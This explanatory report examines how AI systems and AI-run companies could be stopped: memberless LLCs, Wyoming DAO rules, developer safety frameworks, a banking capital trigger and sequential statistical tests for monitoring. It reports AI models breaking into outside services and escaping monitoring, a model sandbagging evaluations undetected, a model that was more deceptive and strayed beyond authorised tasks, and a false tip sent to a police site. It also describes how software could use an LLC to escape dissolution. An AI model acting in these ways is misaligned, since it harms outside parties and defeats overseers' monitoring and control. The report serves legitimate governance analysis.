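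Suppose a fund run by an AI agent has $4 million in cash and 10 million tokens, so liquidation would return $0.40 a token before costs. Traders expect the agent to waste much of the money. The token trades at $0.39 in the market that assumes liquidation and at $0.30 in the market that assumes the fund continues. The liquidation price is 30% higher, so if the required margin is 3%, the fund liquidates. If traders trusted the agent and priced the continuing fund at $0.50, the proposal to liquidate would fail.

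In 2025 a MetaDAO market triggered the liquidation of mtnCapital, an investment fund that had raised its money on the platform. Humans managed the fund, but the same method would work for one run by an AI. Traders do not need access to the AI's code, and those who misjudge the fund lose money. A large holder can still push the price for a while, especially if few people trade. Traders, like shareholders, also have little reason to consider harm to outsiders, so a market might keep a profitable fraud going.

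### A company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible US business form. Its owners are its members, and a contract called the operating agreement contains most of its internal rules. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed an LLC with no members as a legal home for software that does business on its own account. The founder would take four steps:

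1. Form an LLC and become its only member.
2. Adopt an operating agreement that commits the LLC to whatever the software decides.
3. Transfer the software and some money to the LLC.
4. Leave without naming a successor.

Software cannot own property or sign contracts in its own name, but an LLC can. Software that controlled an LLC would therefore gain many of the practical powers of a legal person, even though no legislature had granted them.

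The main obstacle to an LLC without a human owner is that many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. In Wyoming, the last member or that person's legal representative has 90 days to name a new one, according to Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021). Bayern answers that some statutes let the operating agreement override the rule. If they did not, a founder could create two LLCs that own each other, so that each has a member but no human owner.

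In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki (2018) warns about legal entities with no human controllers, which he calls algorithmic entities. He expects them to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-run rivals because software does not risk prison. Having a company's identity would also let the software trade and build up wealth without revealing that it is software. LoPucki adds that a company can move to another state or country if its own becomes stricter, and that governments often do not know who controls the companies they register.

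The shop experiments suggest that a wealthy autonomous company is some way off. But an agent that cannot run a café may still be good at crime. OpenAI's agents, for example, stole credentials from Hugging Face.

### Would the law allow it?

In a newspaper article, LoPucki (2018) described a consensus among legal scholars that anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) answers critics who expect judges to reject Bayern's reading of the law because it is too far outside legal experience, because they fear robots, or because the law exists to promote human rights.

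Bayern's best reply is that the law already tolerates something similar to a memberless LLC. In a post for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) compares it with an LLC whose thousands of members can act only unanimously. No one can realistically overrule the software in either case. He adds that US states generally respect the internal rules of companies formed in other states, so one permissive state could be enough.

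The comparison is weaker for dissolution. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, any member can ask a court to dissolve an LLC whose business is unlawful or can no longer practicably be run under the company's own rules. Each of those thousands of members could go to court alone, whereas a memberless LLC has nobody with that right.

Whether Bayern's argument holds also depends on the country. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* considers it under Swiss law. A Swiss company needs a representative who lives in Switzerland, and a court can dissolve a company that lacks a required governing body. In the UK, every company must have at least one human director.

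### Wyoming's requirement of human control

Wyoming comes closest to answering the question directly. In 2021 it let LLCs register as DAOs, and its law now requires human control. The grounds for dissolution on the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve* are:

- a majority vote of the members
- an event specified in the smart contracts, the articles of organization or the operating agreement
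- a year in which the DAO has approved no proposals and taken no action
- the loss of a lawful purpose, or of control by at least one natural person
- the withdrawal of all members

The 2021 act let the secretary of state order the dissolution of a DAO that no longer served a lawful purpose. The grounds changed in 2022, in a revision that began as Wyoming Legislature's *SF0068* (2022). The current clause adds a requirement that a human be in control but no longer mentions an order by the secretary.

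That leaves a gap in enforcement, because *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114* requires the organization itself to file the statement of intent to dissolve. A DAO no longer under human control would have to report that fact itself. The section also does not define control. A person's approval of whatever the software proposes might count as control, in which case very few companies could be dissolved under this test.

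The inactivity rule is easier to apply, but it targets abandoned organizations. Software that trades every day is never inactive, however dangerous it is, and one action a year might be enough to avoid dissolution.

A founder can also avoid the human-control test by forming an ordinary LLC, because the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) leaves the law unchanged for LLCs that do not choose DAO status. Such a company would face the 90-day rule instead. Wyoming has a separate form for nonprofit DAOs, which need at least 100 members. A DAO that falls below that number normally becomes an ordinary nonprofit association and does not have to close (Wyoming Legislature, 2024).

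### Who could petition

Outsiders would still have some ways to end a memberless LLC, though none was designed for software. The rules vary by state.

| Who could act | What they would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The last member or a legal representative | No evidence; they name a new member, who can then dissolve the company | In Wyoming, the right lasts 90 days |
| Creditors | Proof that the company is not paying its debts | Does not work against a solvent company |
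| The state attorney general | In Delaware, proof that the LLC abused or misused its powers | The official has to discover the problem and choose to sue |
| The state office that registers companies | Unpaid fees, missing reports or no registered agent | Software can pay and file on time |

Creditors have the clearest route, because federal law lets them force a company into bankruptcy. This usually takes three creditors with undisputed, unsecured claims totaling about $21,000, but one is enough if the company has fewer than 12 creditors. A court-supervised trustee can then take over the assets and sell them. Someone the software has injured could use this route after winning a lawsuit if the company did not pay, but a victim who had been paid would have no power to close the company.

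Suppliers could act sooner, because a memberless LLC would still need a bank, a hosting company and probably someone else's AI model. Any of those suppliers could cut it off under the contract terms described earlier, but a supplier that does not know it is dealing with software has no particular reason to investigate.

### Bans on AI personhood and AI managers

Some states have tried to settle the matter by denying AI legal personhood, as Utah did in 2024. These laws do little about Bayern's method, in which the LLC is the legal person and the software controls it.

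Ohio's House Bill 469 targets AI-run companies more directly. Its sponsor introduced it in September 2025, in a legislative session that runs to the end of 2026. As introduced, it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. That would cover most arrangements in which an AI agent formally runs a company, but a human manager who simply followed the agent's advice would probably still comply.

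Enforcement would depend on knowing who controls a company, and the US government now collects less of that information. In March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the US from having to report the people who own or control them. A state could partly make up for this by requiring each LLC to name a responsible person every year and letting the state attorney general petition to dissolve any LLC that cannot.

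## Shutdown conditions set in advance

A shutdown condition is a trigger written before deployment and tied to measured performance or risk. Wyoming's rule that a DAO must dissolve once no human controls it is close to one, but it doesn't specify what counts as control or who checks. A workable condition has to include such details before anyone has a reason to argue about them.

### The parts of a condition

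A complete condition specifies the quantity measured, the threshold, the time window, who measures, who must act, what they must do, and the test for restarting. Suppose an electricity supplier lets an AI agent answer customers, change their tariffs and issue refunds of up to $200. It could adopt this condition before launch:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Conversations with a serious error: a refund the customer was not owed, a change nobody asked for, or the release of another customer's data |
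| Threshold | 28 or more serious errors in 1,400 conversations (2%) |
| Time window | Any seven days in a row, with 200 conversations drawn at random each day |
| Who measures | An outside auditor, using logs that neither the agent nor the product team can edit |
| Who must act | The head of customer service or, if she has not acted within an hour, the engineer on duty |
| Required action | Cut the agent off from accounts and payments, pass customers to staff and keep the logs |
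| Test for restarting | The supplier has fixed the cause, and the auditor finds at most 14 serious errors (1%) in 1,400 new conversations in which staff approve every action before it takes effect |

The restart test is stricter than the threshold because an agent that stays close to 2% would otherwise switch off and on every few weeks. An average can also hide a rare disaster, so the supplier needs a separate trigger for single events, such as one confirmed leak of bank details. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a bad agent from one that had an unusually bad week. Checking the sample costs money, since reviewing 200 conversations a day at three minutes each takes ten hours of work.

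Managers are most likely to dispute the definition of a serious error. If the agent refunds an angry customer who was not owed a refund, for example, they might call it good service. The supplier and the auditor should therefore agree on worked examples before launch, when neither knows whether the agent will meet the conditions for shutdown.

In summer 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule with most of these parts for its own research, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had also broken into four other services. Under the rule, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which page staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development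 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule requires a stop when doubt is unresolved, whereas under most legal powers to stop an AI system, doubt leaves it running. However, OpenAI's published account gives no test for restarting, and the rule can work only where the detectors are running. The detectors add roughly 20% to the computing used by the work they monitor, which is a reason to leave some work unmonitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

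By November, OpenAI had added faster stopping procedures. Research work now halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and the company can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### What the developers' frameworks require

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to precautions. The frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds that mainly govern what the company must do before it trains or releases a model. None of the three specifies a result that would force the company to withdraw a model already in use.

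Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and for automated research. Anthropic reaches the research threshold if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes AI helping to double the rate of AI progress or expects this to happen. On November 10, 2026, it disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had reached this threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

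The policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything as a result. Crossing the research threshold triggers an outside review of the company's risk report if the public version leaves out important information. It can also trigger a promise to delay development and deployment, but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show it has contained catastrophic risks. Anthropic could seldom be sure of either, because several developers are racing one another and keeping much of their work secret.

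Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version in force in 2025 also committed it to withdraw a released model and substitute a less capable one if it could not reduce the risk in any other way. Anthropic dropped these commitments when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

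Anthropic still has to report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models and explain whether their benefits justify those risks. Each report gives the company an occasion to withdraw a model. But its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision, and no measured result automatically triggers a withdrawal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, has the harshest written consequence. A model that reaches the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. An internal advisory group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, using test results and "holistic judgment", and the company's leaders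 can reject its advice. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if it first concludes that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change.

OpenAI has promised to review a released model's safeguards if they seem to be failing, but not to withdraw the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, considers misuse of models released through an API relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. That is a reasonable argument for releasing a model, but it assumes that someone will withdraw it in time, and OpenAI has not committed to any condition for doing so.

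The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* applies when a model reaches a "critical capability level", such as the ability to give serious help with major cyberattacks. An internal body must then accept a written argument that the model is safe before general release. The company also expects to revisit its safeguards after release.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its Critical rule for the first time on August 7, 2026, when it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve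 Astra. It kept its largest training run on hold until August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

The threshold clearly had an effect, since OpenAI delayed valuable work and paid for more monitoring, but smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI itself decided when Astra had crossed the threshold, set the safeguards required to lift the halt, and judged them sufficient. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced a revision in August 2026 but assessed Astra under the 2025 definition.

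OpenAI had some evidence for its confidence. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. An outside examiner with the power to refuse a restart could have checked whether this result held in other settings.

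Astra's automatic stops end a user's task but leave the model running. If a monitor flags a possibly unauthorised action by Astra, a ChatGPT user may have to review it, while a task running through the API stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI can accept such mistakes because each one delays one user, whereas a false alarm that withdrew the whole model would affect everyone.

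### The rule for US agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, a rule for the US government's own AI that applies to systems already in use. It covers high-impact AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, keep people in charge and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that lacks them.

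Whether an AI system must shut down depends directly on whether the agency has completed the required steps, and only indirectly on how well the system works. The agency has to stop using a system that has no impact assessment, even if the system is accurate. This also means that a system that makes too many mistakes may stay in use if its file is complete. The advantage is that an official can check in an afternoon whether an assessment exists, without settling any dispute about error rates.

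Enforcement is the weak point, because each agency judges its own compliance. Its chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting the use of AI, can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. Outsiders cannot easily judge from these documents how well the rule has worked since April 2026. Agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses, but a system may disappear from an inventory because it failed a minimum practice or because its contract ran out.

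OMB can also move the deadline. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to stop noncompliant uses by December of that year unless they obtained an extension or waiver. M-25-21 replaced that memorandum and set a new deadline of April 2026.

### A scale for jailbreaks

When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, there was no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. After the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale it had begun developing with its partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

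- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different attacks it helps with
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 whatever its other scores.

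The same behaviour can therefore score differently over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Based on Anthropic's evidence about weaker models, the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June would also score at or near zero, though officials might have disagreed.

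Measuring danger against existing tools makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a more questionable basis for shutdown. If three companies release equally dangerous models, each adds little to what attackers can already do with the other two, so each jailbreak scores low even though the total danger is high. A developer could correctly object that withdrawing only one model would achieve little, but that is a reason for a rule that covers all three.

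No level on the draft scale for jailbreak severity requires a shutdown. In the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately. The scale could become part of a shutdown condition if a government and the developers agreed on who scores a disputed jailbreak and what must happen at each level.

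### The 2% rule for banks

US banking law has had a numerical shutdown condition since the early 1990s. A bank becomes "critically undercapitalized" when its tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets or less. Tangible equity is roughly what the owners would have left after the bank paid its debts, not counting assets such as goodwill that can't be sold separately. If a bank with $10 billion in assets has only $190 million in tangible equity (1.9%), its regulator must normally put it into receivership within 90 days. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, then usually takes over the bank and sells or liquidates it.

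The regulator can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the two document why it would work better. The decision lapses after another 90 days unless they renew it. If the bank has still not recovered after about a year, the regulator must put it into receivership, with a narrow exception for banks that are solvent and improving.

Congress wrote the rule after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover. Many lost more money, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. The threshold is above zero so that regulators can act while the bank still has some capital left.

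Several things make the 2% figure enforceable. Banks calculate it under common accounting rules and report it every quarter. They face penalties for false reports, and examiners can inspect their books. A public authority has the duty to act, and it does not lose revenue when the bank closes. The FDIC has the money and staff to take over a bank on a Friday and give insured depositors access to their accounts by Monday. If a failure costs the insurance fund a large sum, an inspector general must review how the regulator supervised the bank.

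AI has no equivalent of tangible equity in banking. Developers choose many of their own tests, change them often and can disagree about what a score means. Regulators know from thousands of bank failures how equity behaves before a collapse, but there have been too few AI catastrophes for anyone to know which score precedes one. A regulator also has more reason to hesitate because no public body is prepared to run a withdrawn model for the hospitals that depend on it.

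A bank can fail even while its reported capital is above the 2% trigger. Silicon Valley Bank reported healthy capital until customers rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, and regulators closed it within days. Accounting rules had let it leave about $15 billion of bond losses, nearly as much as its entire equity, out of the calculation. Regulators could still close it because they have separate powers over a bank that cannot pay its depositors. An AI rule would need a similar backstop for dangers that its chosen measure leaves out.

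### Stops without an order

Developers and public bodies sometimes stop AI work when nobody forces them to. These cases show how much written thresholds matter in practice.

| Stop | What prompted it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | Signs of Critical ability in cybersecurity | Written threshold |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | Company standard, applied with judgement |
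| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations, October 2026 | Unintended actions on real websites | Judgement |
| Amsterdam ends Smart Check, November 2023 | Bias and weak results in a live pilot | Judgement, after planned tests |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the model had fallen short of the company's standards for alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for capabilities but not for alignment, so its published thresholds did not require OpenAI to shelve the model. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

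OpenAI may be moving towards a written rule for such cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Reuters report, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, a run would stop if the developer had not produced that documentation.

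Anthropic's stop concerned much smaller harms than its framework covers. In October it disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A simple written condition, such as a stop after any unauthorised submission to an outside website, would have applied in July. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip, so the condition would have made a difference only with better monitoring.

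Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. According to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw (2025), early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the city adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023 the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged more Dutch citizens and more women. It was also no better than the city's own staff at finding applications worth investigating, and officials ended the project.

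Running a limited pilot and testing for bias again during it helped Amsterdam. Caseworkers were still doing the same job, so the city could drop the model without interrupting anyone's benefits.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger requires a shutdown as soon as a measurement crosses a preset threshold, while a discretionary trigger lets someone weigh the circumstances first. The main argument for automatic triggers is that whoever makes the decision at the time may have strong reasons to avoid a shutdown.

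Suppose a one-week stop would cost a developer $30 million, and there is a 5% chance that running the model for that week will cause $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so stopping is better for society. If the developer would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 million, and continuing leaves it $25 million better off on average. Having promised to stop would change its decision only if breaking the promise would cost it more than $25 million in fines, lost customers or reputation.

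Developers can avoid the consequences of a safety commitment by rewriting it. OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model above "medium risk". In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could survive and copy itself independently. In October 2024, the company made that ability a checkpoint for further tests instead. It also revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, a few months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

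Companies are sometimes justified in rewriting a threshold, because they should not have to obey one they have good reason to think is wrong. Anthropic had concluded that the original level of independence was not dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards. As its models approached an earlier research threshold, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that they had crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". But a developer is most likely to find fault with a threshold just as complying with it becomes burdensome. A six-month delay before any weaker threshold takes effect would let the company correct mistakes and stop it from escaping a condition that was about to apply.

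California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their main safety policies separate from the documents they use to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A company may therefore violate its main policy without breaking the law.

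People can manipulate the measurements that automatic triggers rely on. The electricity supplier's managers could lower the agent's error rate without improving the agent by telling it to pass every difficult customer to staff. A capable model might also distort the result itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. Astra did this under instruction, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But a shutdown condition that depends on a test score is unreliable if the model deliberately does badly on the test.

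A person with discretion can act on signs of manipulation that a formula doesn't account for. The jailbreak scale combines a formula with human judgment by letting reviewers raise a score but never lower it. A shutdown condition could work the same way, with a measured threshold that always requires a stop and an official who can order one earlier.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is the best reason to keep some discretion over long pauses in development, but it is a weak objection to short stops. Quick, reversible measures, such as cutting an agent off from payments, are therefore the best ones to trigger automatically. For longer stops, a compromise based on the banking rule would make the stop the default, and the company could avoid it only if an independent body agreed in writing and renewed its agreement every few months.

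## How much evidence should trigger a shutdown

Even a 1% chance that an AI system will cause a disaster can justify shutting it down, if the disaster would do about a hundred times as much harm as a mistaken shutdown. Estimating the chance is harder than setting that threshold, because the worst events have never happened and much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the decision.

### The cost of each mistake

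Suppose that stopping an acceptable system would cost *C*, and that leaving a dangerous one running would cost *L*. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and letting it run has an expected cost of *pL*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *C* is $0.5 billion and *L* is $50 billion, the threshold is 0.5/50.5, or about 1%. These figures and those in the table are illustrative. The table assumes that each measure would prevent the whole $50 billion loss.

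| Measure | Cost if it is a mistake | Stop if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one feature for an hour | $1 million | 0.002% |
| Take the model offline for a week | $50 million | 0.1% |
| Withdraw it for several months | $500 million | 1% |
| Delete the weights | $5 billion | 9% |

*C* should include harm to people who depend on the system, such as hospital patients. *L* should include only the harm that stopping the system would prevent. If attackers could switch to a rival's equally dangerous model, stopping this one would prevent much less of it.

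A 1% threshold means accepting many false alarms. Of 100 systems that each have exactly a 1% chance of being dangerous, about 99 are not dangerous. That may be worthwhile, but staff who have seen dozens of false alarms may start to ignore alarms, and the formula leaves this out unless someone adds it to *C*.

People can also abuse the rule by inflating *L*. If an official values human survival at $1,000 trillion, the threshold for a $500 million shutdown falls to 0.00005%, and almost any allegation would justify one. Nobody can reliably estimate a probability that small. A sensible safeguard is to require evidence with a high likelihood ratio, meaning evidence that is much more likely to appear if the system is dangerous than if it is acceptable.

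### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once, on a sample of a size chosen beforehand. But people who monitor an AI system check the running total every day or every hour, and each check raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

The statistician Stuart Pocock worked out the effect for cancer trials that compare two equally good treatments. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for repeated tests at the 5% level:

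| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Researchers who keep testing a safe model at the same significance level as data accumulates will eventually get a false alarm. Pocock's method limits this risk by making each test stricter. Ten tests at roughly the 1% level carry the same overall risk of a false alarm as one test at 5%. But the researchers must decide in advance how many times they will test, which is hard for a model that may run for years.

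The electricity supplier's rule in the previous section, which stops an agent after 28 serious errors in 1,400 conversations, can stop an agent whose true error rate is below the 2% limit. An agent with a true rate of 1.5% has about an 8% chance of reaching 28 errors in any one week, and over a year it would almost certainly trip the rule at least once. The supplier might accept that, because a false alarm only sends its customers to human staff for a while. A rule that took a widely used model offline would need to produce fewer false alarms.

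### A test that allows constant checking

A sequential test lets people check the data as often as they like. The best-known version, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, tracks the likelihood ratio between two possibilities and stops when the ratio is high enough.

Suppose an operator can tolerate 2 serious incidents per million tasks from its AI agent, but considers 6 per million unacceptable. After *t* million tasks and *n* incidents, the likelihood ratio is 3ⁿ × e⁻⁴ᵗ. Each incident triples the ratio, because incidents are three times as common at the bad rate. A million tasks without an incident divide it by about 55. If the operator shuts the agent down when the ratio reaches 100, taking logarithms gives the condition

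1.0986*n* − 4*t* ≥ 4.605.

At one million tasks, *n* must be at least 8.605/1.0986, or 7.8, so the eighth incident triggers a shutdown.

| Tasks completed | Incidents that trigger a shutdown | Expected at the tolerable rate | Expected at the unacceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 500,000 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 million | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 million | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 million | 23 | 10 | 30 |

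If the agent's true rate is 2 or lower, this test has at most a 1% chance of ever shutting it down, however long it runs and however often the operator checks. This follows from a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939. In the notation of *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023), if *S* is a suitable running measure of evidence that starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such measures as a gambler's wealth. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. The likelihood ratio behaves like that gambler's money at the tolerable rate.

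At the unacceptable rate, the left side of the condition rises by an average of 2.59 per million tasks, so it reaches 4.605 after roughly 1.8 million tasks. The true average is slightly higher, but at most 2.2 million, because the last incident usually pushes the ratio above 100 rather than exactly to it. By 1.8 million tasks, the agent has caused about 11 serious incidents, compared with 3 or 4 at the tolerable rate. That many incidents might be acceptable if they are lost parcels, but not if they are deaths. Stopping at a ratio of 10 would shorten the wait to about 0.9 million tasks, with about 5 incidents, but the lifetime risk of a false alarm could then be as high as 10%.

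The cost rule helps with this choice, because a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of danger estimated beforehand. Suppose the operator should stop when the probability of danger reaches 1%. If its initial estimate was 1 in 10,000, it needs a likelihood ratio of about 100, and if its estimate was 1 in 1,000, it needs about 10. If its estimate was already above 1%, it should not have launched the agent.

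The test is much slower for rates between the two limits. At 4 incidents per million tasks, it takes about 12 million tasks on average to stop the agent, and below about 3.6 per million it may never do so. An operator that wants to catch a rate of 4 quickly should not set the unacceptable rate at 6.

### When the assumptions fail

The worked example assumes that incidents happen independently and that the operator learns of all of them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a deployed model's outputs depend on one another, because they influence later prompts and decisions. Incidents can also share a cause. If someone posts a jailbreak online, eight people might use it in an afternoon and trigger a shutdown. Stopping the agent may well be right, but the 1% limit on false alarms no longer holds. The operator could count causes instead of incidents,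 and use a different trigger for sudden clusters.

Missing reports are more dangerous. If the true rate is 6 per million and half the incidents go unreported, the reported rate is 3, and the test has at most about a one-in-five chance of ever stopping the agent.

Better reporting can also mislead. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which looks for side effects in the records of health organisations, adopted weekly sequential tests in the 2000s. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an early trial of the method suggested that an older whooping cough vaccine caused fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had found the opposite. The recorded seizure rate had been changing over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. An AI company that installs a better monitor may likewise see its incident count jump even though the model has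 not changed. Most sequential methods also assume that past data stay fixed, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, and an AI operator breaks that assumption whenever it reclassifies an old incident.

A long good record can also delay the alarm. After 10 million tasks at the tolerable rate, the left side of the condition averages about −18. If a software update then raises the rate to 6, the test needs nearly 9 million further tasks to reach the threshold. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes one remedy, which is to start fresh tests at regular intervals and stop when any of them raises an alarm. If the operator started one every million tasks, each with a 1% limit, false alarms would average at most about one per 100 million tasks. But the operator would lose the lifetime guarantee, and an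 agent that ran for long enough would probably be shut down by mistake eventually.

### Research on monitoring deployed models

Wald's test works only if the operator can describe mathematically how incidents occur under each possibility. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a method for monitoring a deployed model that makes far weaker assumptions. The method first uses test data to calculate an upper limit on the model's normal error rate. After deployment, it keeps updating a lower limit on the model's average error rate, and it raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The user sets the maximum chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life.

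The method ignores harmless changes in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, then tested it on images distorted in several ways, including blurring, scribbled zigzags and shifting the digit within the picture. They repeated each test 50 times. Only the shift consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although it is arguably the least damaging distortion to a human eye.

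This approach needs someone to find out which answers were wrong, which is slow and expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces this work by having a second AI model judge most of the answers and using a few human-checked ones to correct its bias. In a test on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, the questions became harder at step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the human-checked answers. Stronger AI judges shortened the delay.

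The gain is modest, and the alarm still came 220 steps late. The default setting also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a 1% limit would mean a longer wait. In a separate test on images, a 2025 method that used no human-checked answers never raised an alarm.

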